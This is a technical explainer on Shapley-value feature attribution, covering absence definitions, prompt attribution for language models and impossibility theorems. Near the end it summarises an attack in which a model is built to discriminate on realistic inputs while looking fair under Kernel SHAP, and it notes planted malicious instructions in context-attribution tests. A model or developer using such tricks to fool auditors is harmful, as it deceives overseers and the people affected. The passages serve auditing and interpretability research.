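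When the model is very accurate, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the inputs in S, so conditional scores also show which features carry information about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that uses ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional scores.

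### The cost of modelling the data

Conditional absence requires the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, for every coalition. With 20 inputs, that is about a million distributions. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that these distributions are seldom known, so they must be estimated.

Aas and colleagues estimate the conditional average by assuming a multivariate normal distribution or a related form, or by giving more weight to training cases close to the one being explained. Frye and colleagues train a generative network to fill in absent values, or train a network to predict v(S) directly. The surrogate transformers trained on masked images estimate the same kind of average. Any such method adds a second model with its own errors, so a strange score could come from either model.

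In the LSD test, Frye and colleagues found that scores from the conditional version of Tree SHAP roughly followed the marginal ones, even though this version appears to model the data by using counts of the training cases that reached each branch of the trees. The most predictive feature got extra credit because trees tend to split on it first. Kumar and colleagues add that this version can't credit an input that appears in none of the trees, since the trees hold no information about it.

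### Tests on mortality, loans and genes

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither definition is right in general. Marginal scores describe the model, and conditional scores also describe the correlations in the data. The paper's three supporting examples all use linear or logistic models.

The first model predicts whether a person will die within five years, using US health survey data on 25,535 people. Its inputs are age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of the model, although it was available, so its marginal score is zero. When they included it in the conditional explanation, it got credit and the other scores fell. They suggest this could help reveal a model's indirect dependence on an excluded feature, but note that checking the correlations directly can also do so.

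The second example is a model of loan default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They considered a ranking better if it lowered the predicted log-odds of default faster, and ranking by marginal scores lowered them much faster.

The design of this test guarantees that result. The model is linear in the log-odds, so an input's marginal score is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the test sets that input to its mean. Removing inputs in order of marginal score, largest first, therefore lowers the log-odds as much as any ranking can at each step. Chen and colleagues mention this property of linear models, but they present it as an explanation of the result, not as a limit on what the test can show.

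The test shows that conditional scores can lead applicants to change inputs that have no effect on the decision, but it doesn't show that marginal scores are a reliable guide to what applicants should do. The test changes one column and holds the rest fixed, whereas someone who pays off a loan changes their total debt, their monthly payments and perhaps their credit score at once. A neutral test would account for all the inputs that a real action changes.

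The third example favours conditional absence, and its design is fairer. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by their average score. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

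Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, and it may pick the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group, which helps if the aim is to choose genes for further experiments. The correct answer here comes from the simulation, not from either value function.

When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated inputs, the marginal scores reflected the correlations better. For biological discovery, training such a model may be simpler than estimating the distribution of 1,000 genes.

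### Causes in the real world

Marginal and conditional absence both ignore which feature causes which. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake when people want to know why something happened. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., trained on data from 2011 and 2012. Its inputs include the season and the temperature, and the season affects the temperature but not the reverse.

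They compared two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature and prediction.

| Day | Temperature | Predicted rentals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | 13.00 °C | 6,117 |
| 3 December | 13.27 °C | 6,241 |

The marginal scores gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature, even though 13 °C is fairly cool for early October and warm for December. The causal scores credited both season and temperature and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, citing Kahneman and Miller's psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal.

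Causal scores also split into direct and indirect effects. The direct effect of an input is the change in the expected output when the input takes its actual value and the other absent inputs keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the input shifts that distribution. In the example f = x₁, if x₂ causes x₁, x₂'s score of 0.4 is entirely indirect. Heskes and colleagues note that marginal scores contain only direct effects, so they give no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that affects the output only through other features.

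Calculating the scores requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features. For features that share a place in the ordering, you also have to decide whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from their effects on each other. The data alone can't determine this, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same distribution. In the example, the scores of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as the scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

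Causal absence can also produce impossible cases. If only the temperature is present, and someone has set it to 35 °C, the season still varies as it does in the population. The model then has to predict rentals for a January day at 35 °C, as it would under marginal absence. Causal absence may therefore require a causal order and a model of the data, and still involve running the prediction model on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

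### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige account for causes by weighting some orders more than others instead of changing v. To allow this, they drop the symmetry axiom, but they keep conditional absence. They usually average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, we may want to give all the credit to the cause, which symmetry doesn't allow.

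If x₂ causes x₁ in the example, only the order with x₂ first is left. The scores are then 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so the unused input gets most of the credit. Choosing the reverse order instead, to favour immediate causes, gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders and the choice of v are independent, so one can also use asymmetric orders with causal absence. They worked out the scores for four ways in which two inputs can come to be correlated. With the numbers from the example, the unused input x₂ gets these scores:

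| Why x₁ and x₂ are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| something else causes both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third row shows the weakness of asymmetric conditional scores. If a shared genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, changing one would not change the other. But neither comes first in the causal order, so the method gives the same scores as the ordinary conditional method, including credit for the input the model doesn't use.

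Even a little causal knowledge can make asymmetric scores very different from ordinary Shapley values. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, Frye, Rowat and Feige required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which keeps one in 495 of the possible orders. They averaged the scores over the dataset to measure how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and its asymmetric score includes credit for what it reveals about them.

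However, the asymmetric scores are sensitive to the order. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Declaring that the first input causally precedes the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no causal effect on the second. Causal scores with the usual average over all orders stay at 1/4. Kumar and colleagues agree that the asymmetric method solves the duplicate-column problem when the copy is known to be an effect of the original, but they also consider its dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

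### Software and studies since 2025

Recent releases of Tree SHAP use marginal absence by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The paper describes conditional absence as the relevant choice when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. It also reports that existing tools for conditional importance across a dataset, including the package shapr, give no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and it proposes a method intended to provide them.

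*shapr* (2025), the paper describing that package, argues that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the arguments for both definitions but mainly uses the conditional one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal absence for debugging a model and conditional absence for measuring predictive importance, much as Chen and colleagues did in 2020. Researchers still choose differently, but they increasingly say the choice depends on the question being asked.

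*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) adopts the asymmetric version for gene data and compares the definitions on a linear model with correlated inputs. The marginal score of each variable is its coefficient times its value, whatever the correlations. The asymmetric score of a gene variable also depends on the strength of the correlation and the values of the other variables, so two patients with the same value for that variable can get different scores.

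That makes the scores harder to read, and readers may prefer something simpler. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated the joint-marginal variant the clearest of those they saw. This variant also ignores correlations most completely, since it breaks even the links among the absent inputs, which creates more impossible cases.

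## Attribution over the text a language model reads

A table needs a value in every column, but you can remove part of a prompt by deleting it, without a baseline or a background distribution. Deletion still moves later words forward, and it may break the grammar or put words side by side that were apart. Attribution explains a number, and a language model usually outputs text, so someone also has to choose which number to explain.

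### Units, removals and numbers

Attribution can score the tokens, words, phrases, sentences or whole documents in a prompt. Smaller units give more detail but take more runs of the model, and a single token often means little by itself. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but a score for a sentence doesn't show which words in it mattered.

There are four common ways to remove a unit. Take the word "slow" in "The service was slow but friendly".

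| Removal | Text that remains | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The service was but friendly | the grammar breaks and later words move |
| Mask or placeholder | The service was (blank) but friendly | the model may not treat the symbol as a gap |
| Neutral text | The service was usual but friendly | the new word has its own meaning |
| Rewriting | The service was quick but friendly | the new text may be evidence for another answer |

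Rewriting can also average over several alternatives that another language model proposes, much as prediction difference analysis does with patches of an image.

Attribution can explain the log-probability of the model's original answer. The program keeps that answer fixed and recalculates its log-probability given the altered prompt. This involves no random sampling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and is sensitive to exact wording. If the altered prompt shifts probability from the original answer, "The museum opens at 9 am", to "It opens at nine", the log-probability falls even though the information is the same.

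Another option is to let the model write a new answer and measure its similarity to the original. This works with services that return only text. But "The scan shows cancer" and "The scan shows no cancer" share most of their words, so a similarity measure may rate them as close.

If the answer is a label, the program can use the class probabilities. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) used BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, to classify the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" by industry. They deleted "AI", "lending" or both.

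| Words present | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| AI and lending | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For technology, the Shapley value of "AI" is 0.55 and that of "lending" is −0.22. For finance, the values are −0.31 and 0.48. Deletion suits this example because all four sentences are grammatical.

### One review, two removals

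The choice of removal method can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, the prompt is the review "Not bad, great cast". A simple scorer ignores punctuation and counts "bad" as −2, "great" as +3 and "cast" as 0. It reverses the sign of the word directly after "not", so "not bad" counts as +2 and the whole review scores 5.

| Word removed | Text after deletion | Score | Text with a blank | Score |
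|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | bad great cast | 1 | (blank) bad great cast | 1 |
| bad | not great cast | −3 | not (blank) great cast | 3 |
| great | not bad cast | 2 | not bad (blank) cast | 2 |

Subtracting each score from 5 gives the removal scores. The Shapley values use all eight coalitions of the three words.

| Word | Removal score, deletion | Removal score, blank | Shapley value, deletion | Shapley value, blank |
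|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| bad | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| great | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Deleting "bad" puts "not" next to "great" and turns praise into a complaint, so "bad" gets the highest removal score. Replacing "bad" with a blank keeps "not" and "great" apart, and "bad" gets the lowest score. The Shapley values add up to 5 with either method, but "bad" ranks joint first when words are deleted and last when they are replaced with blanks. Large language models handle word order in far more complicated ways, but deletion can create misleading new phrases for them too.

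### Answers that vary from run to run

Chat models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Shapley's theory, however, assumes that each coalition has one fixed value. Naudot and colleagues examined what happens to the axioms when that value varies.

Completeness fails when the program asks the model again each time it needs the same value and gets different answers. With two inputs, a and b, the value of a alone has a weight of +1/2 in a's score and −1/2 in b's score, so it should cancel when the scores are added. If the two answers have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is off by 0.1.

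Caching fixes this by storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it. It also saves a lot of computation.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy | Model calls for 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, cached answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three inputs | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

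The sliding-window method computes Shapley values within groups of three neighbouring inputs while keeping all inputs outside the group present. It then averages each input's results over the groups that contain it. The figure of 64 applies only if the program reuses answers within each group.

The symmetry and dummy axioms hold only in a weak sense when the model's answers are random. Both depend on measured values matching exactly, and random variation makes exact matches unlikely even for two inputs that the model treats identically.

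Caching keeps one random answer per coalition, so a second run with an empty cache can still give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model look less variable than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, but completeness still fails if the program draws new answers for every comparison. Storing the averages reduces the noise and restores completeness, but it requires more calls. Setting the temperature to zero also makes v(S) fixed if the service then returns repeatable answers, but the scores describe the model at that setting rather than as people normally use it.

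Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which were the inputs, and asked for the most likely disease. A coalition's value was the similarity between the model's answer given only those symptoms and its original answer. They used the uncached Shapley scores as the standard. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached Shapley scores agreed with the standard most consistently, followed by the sliding window, while leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated noticeably. In timing tests with 4 to 10 symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms for leave-one-out and the sliding window.

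This comparison measures agreement with a standard that is random, so some of the disagreement comes from the standard. It's good evidence on how much computation each method needs, but weaker evidence on which method describes the model best. The amount of computation matters even more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since the model must repeat that reasoning for every coalition.

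### Removing whole fields

Some prompts contain records, such as "age:50 workclass:private". A tokenizer may split one field into several tokens, and deleting only the "5" from "age:50" would change the age to 0. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) therefore deletes the whole name-value pair and leaves the instructions unchanged.

Their method explains class probabilities. A language model may spread the probability of one label over several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes", so the program adds up the matching tokens among the ten most probable and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It then compares the class probabilities for the shortened record with those for the full one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2 if they have nothing in common. The value function is

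v(S) = 1 − JSD(full record, record with only S) / ln 2

A field's score is the average v over the sampled coalitions that include it minus the average over those that don't. The sample includes every leave-one-out coalition plus random ones, up to 800 in total. Chaudhary and colleagues call this score a proxy for the Shapley value. Because the score weights nearly all coalitions equally, it is closer to the Banzhaf value, which Faith-Banzhaf extends to interactions.

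The scores also don't show whether a field supported or opposed the prediction. Suppose the full record gives "disease" a probability of 0.5. Removing one field lowers it to 0.2, and removing another raises it to 0.8. Both changes have the same divergence, although the first field supported the diagnosis and the second opposed it. The last step subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and rescales them to sum to 1, so the lowest-ranked field always gets zero, even if it affects the output.

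Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model, on the Adult Income dataset (48,842 people, 14 features) and the Heart Disease dataset (1,025 people, 13 features). They then deleted fields from each record in order of their attribution scores. The probability of the predicted class fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in the order Tree SHAP gave for XGBoost, a tree ensemble trained on the same task.

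Random order is an easy baseline to beat, and the Tree SHAP ranking comes from a different model. On Adult Income, the two models' overall feature rankings correlated at about 0.65, so the models seem to use the features somewhat differently. The test included no order based on deleting single tokens, so it doesn't measure how much it helps to remove whole fields instead. The argument for removing whole fields is still sound, but a model fine-tuned on complete records may not handle incomplete ones well, even if they are correctly formatted.

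### Baseline sentences

A baseline sentence replaces the parts of interest with neutral text. Chen and Guo used FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, and explained a score equal to its probability of positive sentiment minus its probability of negative sentiment. The sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scored 0.94, and the baseline "The company reported financial statement for this year" scored −0.04.

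| Phrase in the sentence | Phrase in the baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| strong | nothing | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

"The company reported" appears in both texts, so it gets no credit. When Chen and Guo replaced "strong" with "stable", the adjective's score fell to 0.57 and the score for "earnings" rose to 0.34. They suggest this is because "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. So the score for "earnings" depends on both the adjective beside it and the baseline phrase.

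In a larger test, ChatGPT-5.2 rated the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. The attribution treated each whole section under a heading such as "Credit Risks" as one input. Six headings give only 64 coalitions, so it was feasible to use every coalition and repeat the calculation 30 times.

Chen and Guo used an empty text as the baseline for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report. The model gave the full text a 10. Credit risks received 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors only 0.22. Chen and Guo consider this reasonable because the bank failed in March 2023. But they attribute the failure largely to rising interest rates and a run on deposits, which are market and liquidity risks rather than credit risks. The model may also have learned about the collapse during training, so its rating isn't necessarily based on the report alone.

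For the shoe company Crocs, they used the 2020 report as the baseline for the 2021 report and measured a change in risk of 5.33. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company-specific risks 1.84, which they link to an acquisition and the debt that paid for it. Economic risks contributed −0.70 as the effects of the pandemic eased. An empty baseline would not explain the change between years, because it also gives credit to risks that were the same in both. The study's confidence intervals cover variation between repeated runs, but not the choice of baseline.

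### Which passage an answer rests on

People or search systems often give a language model documents along with a question. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of this material led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, the sentence contributed to the claim but doesn't support it.

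ContextCite estimates contributions in four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of them, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability of the original answer given what is left, and convert it to a logit.
4. After enough repetitions, fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

The coefficients are the scores. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit uses Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. Unlike Kernel SHAP, the method gives every coalition the same weight and doesn't force the scores to add up to the whole difference.

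A language model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Running it on 32 shortened versions of the text was enough to explain the answer, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well. A linear model would fit less well if the text stated the same fact in several places, because removing one copy has little effect while another remains.

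The method can also explain one sentence of a longer answer by holding the earlier sentences fixed. But if the first sentence already states a fact, the model can repeat it in the third sentence without the document, so the document's score for the third sentence may be low.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs per explanation, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case because a successful attack depends on one passage that nothing else in the documents duplicates.

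### When the model has already learned the fact

Deleting a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability can understate how well the passage supports the answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 with a passage and 0.90 without it. Removing the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.05. If the fact had not been in the training data and the probability without the passage were 0.01, the drop would be 4.55, even though the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases.

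Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling what the models learned. They wrote 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection they used to fine-tune the models, and three came from a collection they held back. They compared the attributions from ContextCite and three other methods before and after fine-tuning, on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B.

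After fine-tuning, scores generally fell for the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which uses the network's internal representations. The passage rankings also changed a great deal. Their average rank-biased overlap, the measure used in the nuSHAP tests, was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3 with the same settings, so some of these rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

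Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should keep the same ranking after the model learns the fact, because a passage that contributed to an answer still does. That is reasonable for corroborative attribution but not for contributive attribution, where a lower score is correct if the fine-tuned model no longer depends on the passage. Fine-tuning may also change the scores for reasons unrelated to the new facts. Comparing the results with those from fine-tuning on unrelated text would help separate these effects.

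Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as coming from the fine-tuning collection or from the one they held back. The labels were right about half the time, as random guesses would be, and the best result was 0.52. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model doesn't need it, and the score alone can't show which.

Redundancy between passages adds to the problem. On Qwen3 32B, keeping only the three passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest preserved the full accuracy gain from all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three could supply much of the same information.

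Running the model once more with no passages helps interpret low scores. If the original answer is still likely, the passages can't have a large total effect, whatever they contain. Editing a fact in a passage can show that the model uses the passage, even if deleting it has no effect. For example, if a passage says a museum opens at nine and the answer changes when you edit the time to ten, the model uses the passage.

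### Masked text as an off-distribution input

Text with missing words can be off-distribution, like a photograph with black patches. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each result by replacing the word with the mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Each score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. The output for the mask token depends largely on the model's initial state and training settings, so the explanations could differ between two models trained on the same words.

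Hase and colleagues object that people expect such a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They don't claim the score is wrong about the model in question; removing the word did change the output by that amount.

Researchers compared five ways of removing tokens on BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, using two datasets and ten training runs for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Since every method removed the same tokens, differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how well the models handled the altered text.

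| Removal | Result without special training |
|---|---|
| Blocking attention to the token | among the two best |
| Mask token | among the two best |
| Deletion | up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| Setting the token's internal representation to zero | up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, for BERT on film reviews |
| Averaging over words proposed by a language model | often more than 10 points worse than the best |

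The last result probably has the same cause as the problem with generated image patches. If "wonderful" is removed from "The film was wonderful" and "terrible" is filled in, the sentence is still normal but the review becomes negative.

Hase and colleagues then trained models on complete texts and copies with most tokens removed. This reduced the loss of accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. As with images, this helps only people who can train the model before they explain it.

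The ranking of methods doesn't carry over directly to current chat models. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in masked words, so the mask token appeared in their training inputs. Models that write from left to right, such as Llama, usually have no such token and process a written placeholder as ordinary text. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals.

Sridhar and colleagues' 2026 tests of missingness bias, which included a language model, suggest that the problem persists. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deletion as a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. The tests of llmSHAP, TabSHAP and ContextCite described above each use only one kind of removal, so they can't show how much the scores depend on that choice. Deleting whole sentences is probably safer than deleting words, because a document missing one sentence usually still looks like a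 normal document.

### Matching the removal to the question

| Question about the prompt | Suitable removal | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model need this passage to give its answer? | delete the whole passage | the answer with no passages, and other copies of the fact |
| Does the answer follow what the passage says? | rewrite the passage with a different fact | that the new fact is plausible |
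| Which field in a record affected the label? | delete the name and value together | how the model handles incomplete records |
| Why did this wording give a different result from another? | use the other wording as the baseline | that the mixtures of the two are readable |
| What changed since the last version of a document? | use the last version as the baseline | that matching sections cover the same subject |
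| Which single word mattered to a model trained with masks? | mask the word or block attention to it | how much text is missing at once |

None of these removals shows whether a passage supports the answer. A person, or another model, has to read the passage and check.

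## Whether the scores predict how the model behaves

People often take a positive attribution score to mean that raising the input would raise the model's output, and a score of zero to mean that the input doesn't matter. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain a model of surgical risk, takes a positive value to mean that the feature generally increases the predicted risk. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the usual reading of a large positive score, that the feature is important for the prediction.

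Saying that a feature "increases the risk" can mean either that this patient's value raised the prediction compared with other patients' values, or that a higher value would raise it further. A Shapley value measures only the first.

A model with one input shows the difference. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution in the population. At x = 1, the output is 2, while the average output is 0 because (x − 1)² averages 2. By completeness, the score for x is the output minus the average, which is 2. But 2 is also the model's maximum output, so raising or lowering x from 1 reduces the output.

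A score of zero can mislead too. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the cosine is 0, which is also its average, so x₁ scores zero. Yet the output is most sensitive to x₁ at this point. Raising x₁ to 0.30 lowers the output by 0.31, and lowering it to 0.20 raises the output by the same amount.

### The impossibility theorem

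*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models, no rule for reading the scores can handle cases like these. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2024.

They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know whether a model has a certain behaviour near x, sees only the attribution scores, and answers yes or no. Enouen and Liu restate three of the behaviours:

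- **Local sensitivity:** whether a small change in one input can change the output by more than a set amount.
- **Recourse:** whether the output is higher on average for slightly higher values of the input or for slightly lower ones. A rejected loan applicant would want to know this.
- **Local spuriousness:** whether the input has no effect on the output near x.

A rule can be judged by its sensitivity and specificity, as in medical testing. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models in a class. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two values add up to 1 whatever percentage the guesser uses.

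The theorem says that if an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, then for every rule based on its scores

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Roughly, it assumes that the references extend beyond the neighbourhood of x that the question is about, and that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with different outputs elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

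### Why no rule can beat guessing

The proof works by keeping the model's behaviour near x fixed and changing its outputs elsewhere to give the score any value we like. Suppose a model has one input, the case being explained is x = 1, and all the references lie well below 0.9. The score is the output at 1 minus the average output over the references.

| Behaviour near x = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Average over references | Score |
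|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −1 | 2 |
| falling | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 2 |
| rising | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | −2 |
| falling | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | −2 |

Each of these models is piecewise linear with only a few segments. The usual rule, that a positive score means a rising output, fails on the second and third rows. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0, which is worse than tossing a coin.

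Other rules can't do better than guessing. Suppose a rule answers "rising" with probability p when the score is 2. Its sensitivity is then at most p because of the first row, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of the second, so the two add up to at most 1. The same construction works with several inputs if the model is a sum of one-input functions, because SHAP and integrated gradients then score each input separately. Seeing the other inputs' scores doesn't help, since those can also be the same for both models.

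### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested such inferences on trained models, with tasks that included recourse and finding spurious features. They present the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for answering yes varies. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal line that guessing would give, although nobody had built these models to make the scores fail.

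Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For recourse, this means sampling feature values slightly above and slightly below the current one, running the model on each, and comparing the average outputs of the two groups. They found that this simple approach can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. That isn't surprising, because the task concerns only the model's outputs at those inputs, so querying the model directly must give the right answer with enough runs.

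Testing the model directly doesn't take many runs either. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 random runs are enough to estimate an average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. The earlier example of Kernel SHAP with 100 background cases took 100,000 runs. But each question needs its own runs, and a person who doesn't yet know what to ask has no obvious place to start.

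### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a rule must fail for some models in the class, but it doesn't show that those models are common.

But someone can deliberately build a model whose scores mislead. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Slack and others, who made models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but looked fair in the scores because they behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. Like the proof, the attack changes the model's behavior where the scores are computed but not where people use the model. An auditor who distrusts the developer should take the worst case seriously.

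The theorem also covers only small changes near x, so it doesn't affect how well a score describes larger changes. In the quadratic example, replacing x = 1 with values drawn from the population lowers the output by 2 on average, exactly as the score indicates. A person can use the score to learn how this case differs from the references, but can't rely on it to decide what to change next.

Linear models avoid this problem because a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. But even for them, the sign of a score doesn't show whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. If f = 2x and x averages zero, the score at x = −1 is −2, although raising x raises the output. The score is negative because x is below average. Dividing the score by the input's difference from its average recovers the coefficient (−2/−1 = 2), but this is impossible when the input equals its average.

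The proof covers SHAP with marginal absence but not with conditional absence. The theorem also doesn't cover occlusion, because removal scores aren't complete, but the same argument applies. A removal score depends only on the model's outputs for x and for the altered inputs. If the replacement values are far from the original, two models can share all of those outputs and still respond in opposite ways to a small change in x.

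Gradients suit local questions better. Enouen and Liu note that gradients pass Bilodeau and colleagues' own test of local sensitivity. But the neighbourhood has to be small compared with the width of the bumps in the function. For f = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the slope ranges from −9 to 11, while the output never differs from x by more than 0.01.

### One score or a whole curve

Enouen and Liu call tests of SHAP against gradients "ill-posed" because a SHAP score describes the height of a function at a point, not its slope. They suggest looking at how the score changes as the input changes. In the quadratic example, the average output is zero, so the score at each x equals the output there: 1.96 at 0.8, 2 at 1, and 1.96 at 1.2. A reader can tell from these three scores that x = 1 is a peak.

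Enouen and Liu prove a version of this for models with many inputs, using conditional absence. If one knows the scores at every point reached by changing one feature, SHAP passes every hypothesis test about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. This only partly answers the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what one list of scores reveals, whereas Enouen and Liu use the scores for many altered inputs. Someone who can compute all those scores could usually query the model directly.

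Enouen and Liu's result gives a practical check, which is to train a generalized additive model (GAM) on the same data. A GAM adds up one curve per feature. If it matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. GAMs, sometimes with added terms for pairs of features, often do well on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap between the GAM and the complex model on a task of identifying birds in photographs. Comparing predictions is a better check than comparing accuracy, because a model that isn't additive can be just as accurate as a GAM.

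Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They start with every model in a known class that gives the observed output for x, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the original one, measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

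| Class of models | Are SHAP scores at one point informative? |
|---|---|
| Decision trees of unlimited depth | no |
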